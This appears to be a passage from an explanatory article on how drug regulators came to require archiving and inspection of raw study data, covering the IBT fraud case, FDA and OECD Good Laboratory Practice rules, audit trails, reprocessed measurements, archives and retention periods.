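# Archiving and Inspection of Raw Study Data in Drug Development, and What Carries Over to AI Capability Testing

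## Why drug regulators require raw study data to be kept

Before a new medicine goes on sale, its maker must persuade a government agency, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it works and is safe enough. The maker runs most of the studies itself or pays another firm to run them. The agency receives a report on each study, with the methods, tables of results and a conclusion. Each report is based on raw data, the original records of what people did and observed during the study, such as the sheet on which a technician wrote a rat's weight, the printout from a blood analyser, or the note that an animal died on a particular morning. Regulators require companies and laboratories to keep these records for years and to open them to inspectors.

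Drug regulators did not always require raw study data to be kept. Until the mid-1970s, they mostly accepted safety reports without question and trusted scientists to supply complete and unbiased data, according to *Development in the 1970s*, a short history from RQA, a professional association for research quality staff. Regulators lost that trust because of two American cases.

### Searle and Industrial Bio-Test

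G.D. Searle was a drug company whose products included the sweetener aspartame. Discrepancies in its animal studies led the FDA to form a task force, which examined 25 of the company's studies and reported serious deficiencies in 1976. In 1977, a second FDA team went back to three of the aspartame studies. Its findings, known as the Bressler report after the team's leader, included errors that no reader of the final study reports could have noticed. For example, the observation sheets listed one rat as alive at week 88, dead from week 92 to week 104, alive at week 108 and dead again at week 112. Because the sheets still existed, the FDA could assess the errors, and it eventually decided that they did not overturn the aspartame results.

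The case of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), in Northbrook, Illinois, was more serious. IBT was what would now be called a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that a company pays to run all or part of a study. The Amicus Journal (1983) put its output at 22,000 toxicology studies over 25 years. That was between 35 and 40 percent of all the tests that private laboratories in the country performed, so a failure at IBT was bound to have effects well beyond the company.

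Seaton (2017), in *An Update on FDA's Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, traces the discovery to a tip that reached the FDA in 1975. An FDA medical officer looked at a two-year rat study and found the data "unbelievably clean". Not one animal had developed cancer, which is hard to believe in rats of that age. Inspectors visited the laboratory in April 1976. In one study, nicknamed the "Magic Pencil" study, staff had never collected the blood and urine samples due at the end. The tables for those measurements were blank in the draft but contained numbers in the final report. In an animal room known as "the Swamp", an automatic watering system worked so badly that four inches of water at times covered the floor. Clogged nozzles and drain hoses drenched some of the rats in cold spray, while others died of thirst.

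Former IBT employees later described the record-keeping. A laboratory assistant testified that he had plotted every body weight he could find for a study of PCBs (industrial chemicals then common in electrical equipment), and that his supervisor had then made up figures for all the intervals with no record. Dead rats lay in their cages until their tissues were too decayed to examine, and live animals replaced dead ones without any record of the switch. The criminal case concerned a different substance, TCC, an antibacterial agent in soap. Prosecutors alleged that the report described a 24-month study although the defendants knew that many of the animals had been on it for much less time, and that the mortality tables omitted a substantial number of deaths. On 21 October 1983, a federal court in Chicago found three former IBT officials guilty of mail fraud and of making false statements to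 the government, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency press release (EPA, 1983).

The customer also influenced some of the reports. Letters disclosed in later litigation show that in 1975 IBT sent Monsanto, its largest client, a draft describing one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". Monsanto's toxicology manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT made the change. A regulator could not have learned from the finished report that IBT had reversed its conclusion.

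Seaton reports that the FDA invalidated 618 of 867 audited IBT studies, or 71 percent, because of discrepancies between how the studies were conducted and their data. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA sets a deadline for pesticide makers* (1983) reported that the EPA had found 801 IBT tests invalid, on a group of 140 chemicals. The two agencies regulate different products, and neither count gives the share of all 22,000 IBT studies that were invalid. The affair threw doubt on the reviews of more than 200 pesticides, and manufacturers had to pay to retest many of them.

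A wider FDA survey, described in RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, found similar problems beyond these two firms. In the same month as the visit to IBT, the chairman of a House inquiry received a letter about "inaccurate, sloppy, and even fraudulent data" behind chemicals that the EPA and the FDA had licensed. The letter is in the U.S. Congress record of the 1976 hearings.

### The rules that followed

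The FDA proposed its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) regulations on 19 November 1976, seven months after inspectors first visited IBT. It published the final rule on 22 December 1978, and the rule took effect in June 1979 as Part 58 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. GLP is a set of rules on how laboratories plan, perform, record, report and archive nonclinical safety studies, which test a product's safety without using human subjects.

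Much of Part 58 corresponds to what had gone wrong at IBT. The current text, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), requires each study to have a single study director. The director must make sure that staff record and verify all experimental data, including unexpected responses, and that they note unforeseen circumstances, such as a flooded animal room, when they occur. A quality assurance unit, whose members take no part in the study, inspects the work in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. This comparison would have exposed the filled-in tables of the Magic Pencil study. The laboratory must also provide an archive with restricted access, and FDA staff may inspect and copy the study records.

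If a laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. The applicant must still submit the results wherever another law or regulation requires them. Otherwise, a company could avoid submitting an unfavorable study by having the laboratory refuse inspection.

The EPA followed in November 1983 with its own standards for tests of pesticides and toxic substances, and named IBT as the reason. In August 1989 it issued a broader pesticide rule, EPA's *Good Laboratory Practice Standards* (1989). This rule extended GLP beyond laboratory animal studies to field tests, studies of ecological effects and of what happens to a chemical in the environment, and some tests of whether a product works.

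The FDA last revised Part 58 substantially in 1987. It asked for ideas on modernizing the rule in December 2010 and published a full draft, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016), that August. The draft would have required a formal quality system, given laboratory management more duties, added rules for studies spread over several sites, and required archiving within two weeks of a study's completion. Seventy-eight parties had responded by the time comments closed in January 2017. In September 2025, the *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) of HHS, the FDA's parent department, listed a new GLP proposal that would also withdraw the 2016 one, with a target date of August 2026. The agenda classed it under "long-term actions", which Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* describes as items still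 in development on which agencies expect no early action. As of that agenda, the 2016 proposal had been neither finalized nor withdrawn, and laboratories were still working to the older text.

### One study, many countries

Chemicals and medicines cross borders, and a company that had to repeat its rat studies for every national authority would spend far more money and use far more rats. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of industrialised countries, took up this problem in 1978, when an expert group under American leadership began work using the FDA's 1976 text as its basis (OECD, 1998). The OECD's Council adopted the group's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice in 1981. A second group, led by Germany, revised them in 1995 and 1996, and the Council approved the revision in November 1997. The European Commission's *Commission Directive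 1999/11/EC* (1999) then gave European Union member states until 30 September 1999 to bring the revised Principles into national law.

The Council attached the Principles to its decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in France tests a compound according to an OECD test guideline and under GLP, Japan, as another member, must accept the data for its own assessment of the compound. Both conditions are necessary because the guideline specifies which experiment to perform, while GLP specifies how the laboratory runs and documents it. The Japanese authority may weigh the results differently from the French one, but it may not ask for the experiment to be repeated merely because it was done abroad.

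The OECD expected that ending duplicate testing would save governments and industry time and money, and it also wanted to keep differing national rules from becoming barriers to trade. But the arrangement makes each authority depend on other countries' inspectors, because an authority that accepts a foreign study has usually never seen the laboratory. If one member country enforces GLP laxly, all the others may accept unreliable data from it.

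### From animal study to application

Before a company can give a promising compound to people, it must show that doing so is reasonable. Under the rules, the company is the sponsor, which commissions a study and submits its results. The sponsor may use its own laboratory or hire a contract research organization (CRO). If it hires a CRO, it must tell the CRO that the work is part of a Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) study. The laboratory that gives the compound to the animals or cells is the test facility ("testing facility" in Part 58). Its management appoints a study director, a scientist who is responsible for the whole study. The study officially starts when the director signs the protocol and ends when the director signs the final report. Early exploratory work to find out whether a compound has any use falls outside GLP.

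The sponsor sends the safety results to the regulator with a request to begin trials in people. If the trials go ahead, clinical investigators, usually physicians at hospitals or clinics, give the drug to volunteers and patients and record what happens to them. The sponsor often hires another CRO to organise the trials and check on the sites. When the sponsor believes it has enough evidence, it gathers everything, from the first toxicity studies to the last trial, into an application to market the drug. The regulator reviews the application and can send inspectors to the places where the work was done. Part 58 covers safety studies that support either the request to begin trials or the application to market the drug.

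The first of these steps is changing. In September 2026 the FDA issued a rule that replaces "animal tests" and similar terms in its drug regulations with "nonclinical tests", to make clear that evidence for starting trials can also come from human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models. The agency says the rule does not ban animal studies or change the standard of evidence (FDA, 2026). According to *Beyond Animal Testing* (The National Law Review, 2026), the rule is due to take effect on 4 February 2027 unless the agency withdraws it because of significant objections.

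Three sets of rules with similar names apply during drug development. GLP governs nonclinical safety studies. Good clinical practice (GCP) governs trials in people and has to protect the participants as well as the data. FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026) calls it the scientific and ethical foundation of the agency's decisions. Good manufacturing practice governs how factories make and control the product, and the U.S. rules for drugs are in parts 210 and 211 of title 21.

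### Reconstruction

The regulator at the end of this chain has watched none of the work. Almost everyone earlier in the chain gains if the drug succeeds, and the CRO gains if the client comes back. The regulator can ask for records that show what staff did, who did it, when, and with what result, so that the study can be reconstructed without depending on anyone's memory. Part 58 includes this purpose in its definition of raw data, which are the records "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report".

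If a table in a report gives the average weight of 50 rats in week 52 as 410 grams, an inspector cannot tell from the table alone whether that average is honest or invented. To check it, the inspector asks for the 50 weights, each with a date and the initials of the person at the scale. These should match the mortality log, because a rat that died in week 40 cannot have a weight in week 52. They should also match the feed records, the scale's calibration sheet and the staff roster for that day. Each of these records was kept for some other purpose, often by someone else. The people who write a report know what it is supposed to show and can quickly make it consistent with itself, but it is much harder to make a dozen working records match a false table, especially if they were archived under someone else's control before anybody knew they would matter.

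Regulators can also check a study by having it repeated. This is better in principle, because a second experiment tests the finding as well as the records. But repeating a two-year rat study takes two more years, and in the meantime regulators must decide without good evidence whether to allow the product on the market. Pesticide makers that had relied on IBT went through a long period of this uncertainty. Repeating a study also cannot settle whether the first laboratory was honest. Two groups of rats can differ by chance, so a different result could mean that the first study was fraudulent, careless or merely unlucky.

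Reconstructing a study depends on records made at the time of the observations. Records made later, from memory or to fit a conclusion, can pass for originals, and an archive cannot restore an observation that nobody wrote down. The Searle investigators could question why a rat was recorded as having died twice because someone had filled in a sheet each week, even though the entries were wrong. In IBT's PCB study, no sheets existed for the missing intervals, and investigators had only the numbers that the supervisor had supplied.

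## What must be written down while a study runs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new compound harms rats when given daily for 90 days. It hires a CRO, whose staff divide 80 rats into four groups of ten males and ten females. One group gets only the liquid used to carry the compound. The others get 10, 30 or 100 milligrams of the compound per kilogram of body weight each day. Staff weigh every rat once a week, take blood at the end, and then kill the animals and examine their organs. A real laboratory running this study under GLP would have to keep the records described here.

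### The plan and changes to it

The laboratory first writes down what it is going to do, in a document that American rules call the protocol and the OECD calls the study plan. Part 58, FDA's *Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1987), lists twelve items for it. Some identify the study by its purpose, compound, sponsor and test facility. Others cover the rats' number, sex, strain, age, weight range and supplier, and how staff will tell them apart. The protocol also sets out the diet, each dose, the type and frequency of measurements, and the records staff will keep. It must name the proposed statistical methods and the steps against bias, such as assigning rats to groups at random.

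If the protocol already names the statistical test, a scientist who dislikes the results will find it harder to change the analysis unnoticed, because anyone who compares the report with the protocol can see the difference.

The protocol must carry the date the sponsor approved it and the study director's dated signature. In this example, the director signs on 19 January 2026, two weeks before the first dose. In Switzerland, the laboratory's management must also sign, according to the *Guidelines for the Acquisition and Processing of Electronic Raw Data* (2025) from AGIT, a working group of Swiss GLP inspectors and industry staff.

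Few studies run exactly as planned. In the fifth week, the sponsor asks for an extra blood sample on day 43 to measure how much of the compound reaches the blood. The study director writes an amendment describing the new sample and the reason for it, signs and dates it, and files it with the protocol. A month later the air conditioning fails overnight, and the animal room reaches 28 degrees, above the protocol's limit of 24. This is a deviation because the departure from the protocol was unplanned. Staff record it when they discover it, and the study director considers whether the heat could have affected the results.

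The OECD Principles define an amendment as an intended change to the study plan after the study has begun, and a deviation as an unintended departure from the plan. Part 58 distinguishes them less clearly. It requires the quality assurance unit to check that no deviation took place without "proper authorization and documentation", but nobody can authorise an unintended event, such as an air conditioner breaking down, in advance. The study director can only acknowledge it afterwards and record what was done about it.

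The dates on these documents help distinguish planned changes from mistakes. If staff forgot the blood samples on day 43 and the director signed an amendment cancelling them on day 50, the dates would show that the amendment came after the samples were missed. Dates help less when an amendment is made in time but for a bad reason. A director who had seen early signs of liver damage could cancel the remaining liver tests and give a plausible explanation. The file would still show that the laboratory had planned those tests and when it dropped them.

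The protocol might require rats to be weighed weekly, but the written instructions for weighing them belong in the laboratory's standard operating procedures, which cover routine work. If staff depart from a procedure during a study, the study director must authorise the change and the raw data must include a note of it. The laboratory also keeps every old version of each procedure, with its date, so that an inspector can find the instructions that applied on a given day.

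### What counts as raw data

Under section 58.3(k) of Part 58, raw data must be necessary for reconstruction and must result from "original observations and activities" of the study. They can include worksheets, memoranda, notes, photographs, computer printouts, dictated observations and data from automated instruments. An exact copy may substitute for the original, as may a word-for-word typed transcript of a tape if someone has dated it and signed to confirm its accuracy.

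Under this definition, the 20 body weights from one group on one day are raw data, but their average is not, because anyone with the weights can calculate it. If a technician writes a weight on a paper towel and copies it onto the proper form an hour later, the towel is the original record and the laboratory should keep it. Raw data also include records about things other than the rats, such as their feed and water. Part 58 requires the laboratory to test both periodically for contaminants that could interfere with the study, and to keep the results as raw data. Without those results, a reader could not rule out that something in the feed had caused the liver damage.

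Section 58.130(e) requires people to enter data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date each entry on the day they make it, and sign or initial it. A person who changes an entry must leave the original readable, give a reason, and date and sign the change. Automated systems are exempt from the ink requirement, but they must identify the person responsible for entering data, and changes to that data must meet the same conditions.

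### Correcting one body weight

On 16 March, day 43, a technician named K. Moreau weighs rat 37. The balance shows 312 grams, but she writes 321. The rat weighed 306 grams a week earlier, so the jump looks odd. She reweighs the animal, and the balance shows 312 again. She draws a single line through 321, so that it stays legible, and writes 312 beside it with the words "digits transposed, animal reweighed", her initials and the date.

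If the person recording the data replaced the original sheet with a neater one showing only the corrected number, a reader would not know that the number had changed, let alone whether she had fixed a mistake or altered an unwelcome result.

If Moreau types the weight into a computer system instead, the software has to preserve the same information. It does so in an audit trail, an automatic log of changes to the data. AGIT summarises its contents as what, when, who and why. For rat 37, the trail might contain these lines:

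| Line | Date and time (UTC) | User | Record | Old value | New value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 March 2026, 08:14:22 | k.moreau | Rat 37, day 43, body weight | none | 321 g | first entry |
| 2 | 16 March 2026, 08:16:05 | k.moreau | Rat 37, day 43, body weight | 321 g | 312 g | digits transposed, animal reweighed |
| 3 | 22 May 2026, 15:48:31 | lab | Rat 37, day 43, body weight | 312 g | 302 g | correction |

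Line 1 records the mistaken entry. Line 2 shows that the same person changed it less than two minutes later, while the rat was still at hand, and gives a reason that fits the two numbers.

In line 3, someone lowered the weight by ten grams nearly three weeks after the last dose, when the rat could no longer be weighed. The user name "lab" belongs to a shared account, so anyone with the password could have made the change. The stated reason, "correction", does not explain why the weight was changed. The change may still be honest, for instance if someone had found a printout from the balance that showed 302 grams. A table in the final report would show only the 302 grams. With the audit trail, an inspector can see that the weight was changed and ask the laboratory why, though the trail alone does not establish whether the change was honest.

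### ALCOA

Regulators often summarise these requirements with the acronym ALCOA, for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Ren (2026), in *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, a presentation on generic drugs by an FDA official expressing personal views, gives a one-line definition of each. WHO's *Guideline on data integrity* adds four more terms, complete, consistent, enduring and available, and calls the longer list ALCOA+. The rat study could fall short of each in ways like these:

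| Term | Meaning | A failure in the rat study |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who made it | Three technicians share one login |
| Legible | Other people can read it | New software cannot open the old files |
| Contemporaneous | The entry dates from the time of the activity | A technician enters Monday's weights on Friday |
| Original | It is the first record or a verified copy | Someone copies weights from a scrap of paper and throws the scrap away |
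| Accurate | It is truthful and free of errors | The balance reads five grams too high |
| Complete | Nothing is missing, including repeated tests | A file transfer leaves out some blood results |
| Consistent | The records agree with one another | A rat has a body weight dated after its death |
| Enduring | The record lasts as long as anyone may need it | A disk fails and there is no second copy |
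| Available | A reviewer can obtain it on request | Nobody can find the notebook |

Accuracy is the hardest of these to judge from the record itself. A technician who invents a weight and types it in on time under her own name produces an entry that is attributable, legible and contemporaneous. A reviewer must compare the entry with something else to find out that it is false.

AGIT suggests that laboratories use the list to look for weak points in advance. Staff trace each kind of data from the instrument to the archive and ask at every step which criterion could fail. They then estimate the risk by multiplying the severity of the damage by its probability. In one of AGIT's examples, an instrument stores its results on its own computer, and the laboratory copies them once a week. If the disk fails just before a copy is due, the laboratory loses a week of data. The remedy is to base the backup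 schedule on how often the data change.

### Rules for electronic records

When the FDA wrote Part 58, most laboratory records were on paper. In 1997 it added Part 11 to title 21 to set the conditions for accepting electronic records and signatures in place of paper records and handwritten signatures. Part 11 applies to records that another FDA rule, such as Part 58, requires. The laboratory must show that its software works as intended, limit access to authorised people, and be able to give inspectors complete copies. Whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, the system must add an entry to a secure, time-stamped audit trail, which the laboratory must keep for at least as long as the record itself. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as review or approval.

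The requirement to give a reason for a change comes from Part 58, not from Part 11's rule on audit trails, so a laboratory has to read the two parts together. Reading them together became more important in 2003, when the FDA announced that it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and use its discretion in enforcing several provisions, including the one on audit trails. Part 58, including its rule on corrections, stayed in force.

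The OECD has issued two advisory documents on the subject. OECD's *Application of GLP Principles to Computerised Systems* (2022), document 17, dates from 2016 and covers computerised systems, from a simple balance to a database that runs a whole laboratory. OECD's *GLP Data Integrity* (2021), document 22, covers data on paper and on computers. The British medicines regulator told the laboratories it monitors to review their processes against document 22 in MHRA's *Updated data integrity requirements for GLP monitoring programme members* (2021).

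Much of this guidance concerns metadata, the information that gives a measured value its meaning. If the value is "312", the metadata identify it as the weight in grams of rat 37 on day 43, and record which balance was used, at what time and by whom. If someone exports only the weights to a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet can't be used to reconstruct the study.

The user name is reliable only if each person has a separate login. If a system allows only one account, AGIT accepts a logbook of who used it and when. A system administrator may be able to delete files, alter the clock or switch off the audit trail, so OECD Document 17 advises against giving administrator rights to anyone with a potential interest in the data. An analyst, for example, should not administer the system that stores their own results. No one involved in the study, including the study director, should be able to change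 the audit trail's settings.

A login identifies a person, but signing a document requires a further step. The OECD treats re-entering the password as the minimum and considers pressing a function key after logging in insufficient. This makes signing a deliberate act, which matters for documents such as the protocol and the final report. Routine entries in the audit trail need only the login.

Some equipment has no audit trail and doesn't need one. According to AGIT, this is true of a temperature logger whose readings nobody can alter. Older instruments are more difficult when people can change their data without leaving a trace. In the Japan Society of Quality Assurance's *Result of the Survey* (2026), one laboratory with such equipment reported installing additional software to create the missing trail. Another could find no replacement for its instrument and relied on a written procedure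 for corrections, review and approval. Such a procedure is weaker than an automatic log because it works only when people follow it.

### Why a printed chromatogram is not enough

For some instruments, such as a balance that prints one line for each weighing, a printout is the whole record, but a chromatograph has more to record than its printout shows. The laboratory in the rat study uses a chromatograph to check that its dosing liquid contains the right amount of the compound. A pump pushes a sample through a tube packed with fine particles, and different substances take different times to come out. A detector measures them as they emerge, and its signal is plotted against time to make a chromatogram. The chromatogram has a peak for each substance detected, and the area under each peak is proportional to the amount of that substance.

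Someone, or some software, must decide where each peak begins and ends and where the baseline beneath it runs. This step is called integration, and it can change the result. The liquid for the high-dose group should contain 10 milligrams per millilitre, and the laboratory accepts anything from 9.0 to 11.0. Calibration with known samples has shown that each milligram per millilitre produces 50,000 units of area, so:

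concentration = peak area ÷ 50,000

With the software's default settings, the area is 440,000 and the concentration is 8.8, which fails. The analyst thinks the software has drawn the baseline too high and lowers it. The area rises to 455,000 and the concentration to 9.1, which passes. The analyst may well be right, but a printout of the second version shows a normal peak and an acceptable number, and a reader cannot move the baseline back.

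A full record therefore includes the original signal, the integration settings, the calibration, the list of samples in the run, and the audit trail. Document 17 permits a laboratory to use printouts as raw data, but the OECD expects the printouts to include all the electronic data, along with the metadata and any changes needed to understand the data. Document 22 goes further and, as AGIT explains, laboratories should keep dynamic data, which a user can reprocess, in a dynamic format. A PDF of a chromatogram is static, so a user cannot reprocess it.

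### Reprocessed and repeated measurements

Moving the baseline is a form of reprocessing, which means calculating a new result from the same signal. This is often necessary. In an example from AGIT, the default settings counted many noise peaks as substances. The analyst adjusted the settings until the software picked out only the relevant peaks, then identified several of them as breakdown products of the compound by running known substances for comparison. The third evaluation was the useful one, but AGIT still advises keeping the results of the first two and justifying the choice of the reported version. An adjustment that removes noise can also remove the small peak of a real breakdown product, and someone checking for this needs the earlier versions. In Document 17, the OECD also expects the system to mark a re-integrated chromatogram permanently.

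In a repeat analysis, the laboratory measures the sample again and obtains a new signal. It may have good grounds, such as an air bubble in the pump or the wrong vial in the tray. The danger is that it repeats only the results it does not like. Suppose that the dosing liquid really contains 8.9 milligrams per millilitre, slightly too little, and that random error gives each analysis a 30 percent chance of reading 9.0 or more. One analysis will wrongly pass the liquid 30 percent of the time. If the analyst may try up to three times and stop at the first pass, and the errors are independent, the chance becomes:

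1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

The liquid now passes about 66 percent of the time, although every reading is genuine. A report that gives only the last reading hides the selection.

For this reason the laboratory has to keep discarded results and record why it discarded them. AGIT calls for a justification whenever the final report leaves out data because someone repeated the measurement or the processing. A reason has more weight if the analyst wrote it down before seeing the second result, and more still if the laboratory's procedures already set out when to repeat a test and which value to report. Ren lists questionable repeat analysis among the anomalies that can lead FDA reviewers to investigate data on generic drugs.

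The same principle applies to calculations inside a database, where data may pass from one table to another without a printout. In an answer added to its GLP FAQ on 10 August 2026, the OECD wrote that laboratories should be able to trace processed data back to the raw data and fully reconstruct every processing step.

### The final report

After the last tissue has been examined, the study director brings the results together in a final report. Under Part 58, the report must describe the methods, the animals, the doses, the statistical analysis and every calculation performed on the data. It must also include the procedures in the approved protocol and any changes to them, such as the extra blood sample on day 43, and describe all circumstances that may have affected the quality of the data, such as the hot night in the animal room. The quality assurance unit adds a signed statement with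 the dates of its inspections. The report also lists where the laboratory will store the raw data and specimens, so that an inspector can find them.

The study director is responsible for all of this, including the interpretation of the results, and the FDA calls the position the "single point of study control". But the director relies on others for much of the content, such as the rats' weights and the condition of their livers, so the specialists sign too. The pathologist who examined the tissues writes, signs and dates a separate report, which is included in the final report. If the director's summary leaves out liver damage that the pathologist found, a reader can see the discrepancy in the same document.

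By the time the director signs the report, the raw data should be in the archive or on their way there. If someone later finds an error, the director must correct it through an amendment rather than by issuing a corrected version. The amendment must identify the part of the report that changes and give the reason, and the person responsible must sign and date it.

That rule applies only after the report is signed, and a sponsor can try to influence the report before then. IBT changed its wording for Monsanto at the draft stage, so a rule on amending final reports would not have exposed the change. In May 2020 the OECD published a position paper on sponsors' possible influence over the conclusions of GLP studies, according to *OECD Documents on Good Laboratory Practice*, a list kept by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR). Document 22 also covers keeping e-mail correspondence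 in electronic form, according to AGIT. If a sponsor asked for such a change by e-mail today, the laboratory's files could show who asked for it and what the draft said before.

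## The archive: what is kept, who controls it and for how long

Once the study director has signed the final report on the rat study, the technicians move on to other work and the animal room is used for other rats. Inspectors may not ask about the study for another year or two. Under GLP, the archive is meant to prevent anyone from losing the records, letting them decay or altering them to look better in the meantime. It may be a building, a room, a locked cabinet or an area of a computer system.

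The American rules are in two short sections of Part 58. Section 58.190, reproduced in FindLaw's *Storage and retrieval of records and data*, covers what a laboratory keeps and how it stores it. Section 58.195 sets the retention periods. Most of the practical detail comes from number 15 in OECD's GLP series, *Establishment and Control of Archives that Operate in Compliance with the Principles* (2007), which is advisory and does not override national law.

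### What goes into the archive

Section 58.190 requires the laboratory to keep all raw data, documentation, protocols, final reports and specimens from a study. The exceptions are specimens from mutagenicity tests, which look for damage to genes, and wet specimens of blood, urine, faeces and other body fluids. For the rat study, the archive receives the signed protocol and the amendment for day 43, every weight record with its audit trail, the chromatograms, the note about the hot night, the pathologist's report and the preserved tissues.

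An inspector also needs records that do not belong to any one study. Staff used the balance that weighed rat 37 in dozens of other studies, so its calibration record is one of these. Others are training records, the animal room's temperature log, the floor plan and old versions of the standard operating procedures. The OECD calls these facility records and expects the laboratory to archive them too. Staff archive a study's files when the study ends, but a temperature log continues from one study to the next, so management has to set regular intervals for archiving it.

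The rules differ on whether laboratories must keep letters and e-mails. The EPA's pesticide rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Reporting of study results*, requires them to keep correspondence about interpreting and evaluating data, even when it is not part of the final report. That would clearly cover a letter like the one in which Monsanto's toxicology manager asked IBT to reword its conclusion. The FDA's rule, section 58.190, has no equivalent clause, so a laboratory working only under that rule could argue that such a letter is not "documentation" of the study. Document 15 is closer to the EPA's position and includes phone notes and faxes among its examples of what to keep.

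### The handover

Before records go to the archive, the study director draws up an inventory and confirms that they are complete. The archivist checks what arrives against the inventory and acknowledges receipt. The director is responsible for the integrity of the records until then, and the laboratory's management is responsible afterwards.

Suppose the inventory lists 13 weekly weight sheets and the archivist counts 12. The people who filled them in still work nearby and can look for the missing one. If nobody had counted, an inspector who noticed the gap in 2029 could not tell whether the archive had lost the sheet, the laboratory had thrown it away or nobody had weighed the rats that week.

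The archivist checks the boxes against an inventory that the study director wrote, and has no list of everything the study produced. If the director leaves an unwelcome repeat analysis out of both the inventory and the boxes, the two will still match.

The OECD expects the transfer to the archive during the study or immediately after it ends. It sets no number of days and lets management choose a period that meets national law. A long delay is risky because the people who wrote the report hold the data behind it until the transfer.

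### Access, loans and the index

Section 58.190 makes one identified individual responsible for the archive and allows only authorised personnel to enter. The OECD adds a back-up archivist and asks management to avoid conflicts of interest in both appointments. It has not ruled out a study director also serving as archivist, although custody of their own raw data would seem an obvious conflict. A laboratory with six employees may have few other people to appoint. In its GLP FAQ, the OECD advises judging such combinations case by case, according to workload and possible conflicts, and suggests that laboratories discuss them with their monitoring authority.

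Visitors should enter only with the archivist or archive staff, and the archive keeps a record of their visits. Emergency crews may enter alone.

Records sometimes have to leave the archive. If a regulator asks about the livers of the high-dose rats in March 2028, for example, the study director may want the pathology file to prepare an answer. According to the OECD, the laboratory's procedures should specify who may take records out, who authorises it and how soon the records must come back. The archivist logs the loan and follows it up if the file is late. When the file returns, the archivist checks that it is complete and unaltered, and reports any discrepancy to management. It is safer for the director to read the file in the archive or work from a copy, because one changed digit in 400 pages would be easy to miss.

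Section 58.190 also requires an index that permits "expedient retrieval". The OECD calls for an index that covers everything needed to reconstruct a study, from both the study files and the facility records. A list of study numbers would not be enough, because it would lead to the rat study's boxes but not to the calibration record of the balance. An inspector who starts with the entry of 312 grams for rat 37 should be able to find out which balance K. Moreau used and how accurate it was in March 2026.

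The remaining advice on storage concerns ordinary hazards, such as leaks from water pipes that run through the archive, and rodents and insects that eat paper. The OECD considers an automatic fire or smoke detector necessary in most cases, and freezers may need back-up power. If any material requires a particular temperature, the laboratory should monitor the storeroom's temperature and keep the readings. It also needs a written plan for fire, flood, theft and sabotage.

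### Contract archives and closures

Section 58.190 allows a laboratory to use a commercial archive, or to keep raw data and specimens elsewhere as long as its own archive refers specifically to that location. The OECD holds a contract archive to the same standard as a laboratory's own, including a qualified archivist and written procedures. A formal agreement should cover what the archive holds and for how long, who may see it, and how the archive will return or dispose of it. Quality assurance staff from the laboratory or the sponsor should inspect the archive periodically.

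When records move between archives, the archivist prepares chain-of-custody papers that describe them. The recipient checks the delivery against the papers, and everyone involved keeps a copy.

If a laboratory goes out of business, section 58.195 (in the text on FindLaw) requires all raw data, documentation and other retained material to be transferred to the study sponsor's archives, with written notice to the FDA. The EPA's rules apply the same requirement to a contract archive that closes. Under the OECD Principles, the records go to the sponsor only if the laboratory has no legal successor, so a company that buys the laboratory may keep them. Under Document 15, the laboratory should warn both its sponsors and the national monitoring authority, which will normally inspect the new archive after the move.

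Facility records are harder to place because if 20 sponsors relied on the same balance, only one of them can have the original calibration record. The OECD expects management to agree with the sponsors on a suitable archive and on access to it. *Archives* (Riggsbee, 2026), a presentation by an employee of the agrochemical company Syngenta, advises laboratories to plan for closure and to tell business partners and family about the plan. This is sensible for a firm that depends on one or two people.

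Transferring the records to the sponsor keeps them from being thrown away, but it gives them to the company with the most to lose if they look bad. The sponsor must store them under GLP conditions, and the chain-of-custody papers would reveal a missing box. Those papers would be much less useful for detecting that someone at the sponsor had replaced a page in one of the boxes.

### Retention periods

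Section 58.195 lists three periods, and a laboratory has to keep its records only for the shortest one that applies:

- at least two years after the FDA approves the application that the study supports;
- at least five years after the company submits the results to the FDA;
- at least two years after the study ends, in other situations, such as when nobody submits it.

Suppose a company submitted a study with a marketing application in June 2021 and the FDA approved the drug in June 2022. The two possible dates are:

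approval + 2 years = June 2024

submission + 5 years = June 2026

The laboratory may dispose of the records in June 2024. The five-year period ends first only if approval takes more than three years. If the FDA had approved the drug in June 2025, the two-year period after approval would have run to June 2027, and the laboratory could have disposed of the records in June 2026, when the five-year period ended. June 2026 would also apply if the FDA never approved the drug.

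The two-year period after approval does not apply to studies that support an investigational new drug application, which is the request to begin trials in people, or the equivalent request for a medical device. The laboratory must keep the records of these studies for five years after submission. This exception probably covers the 90-day rat study, since sponsors run such studies to start trials. The June 2024 date is therefore right only for a study the company did not use for that purpose, such as a long cancer study first submitted with the marketing application.

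Section 58.195 leaves unclear which submission starts the five-year retention period when a company submits the same animal study twice, once to begin trials and again to market the drug. If the company submitted the study in June 2016 and June 2021, the period could end in June 2021 or June 2026.

The EPA has two further rules, one for pesticides and one for other chemicals. The chemicals rule appears in *Reporting of study results* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations. It covers several kinds of studies, including those the EPA requires through a "test rule" for a particular chemical. The table uses the same submission and approval dates throughout and assumes a test rule that took effect in March 2020.

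| Rule | Minimum period | Records must last until |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, study supports only a marketing application | The shorter of two years after approval and five years after submission | June 2024 |
| FDA, study supports a request to begin trials | Five years after submission | June 2026 |
| EPA, pesticides | The longer of five years after submission and the time the sponsor holds any relevant permit | June 2026, or the end of the last permit if that is later |
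| EPA, chemicals under a test rule | Ten years after the test rule takes effect | March 2030 |

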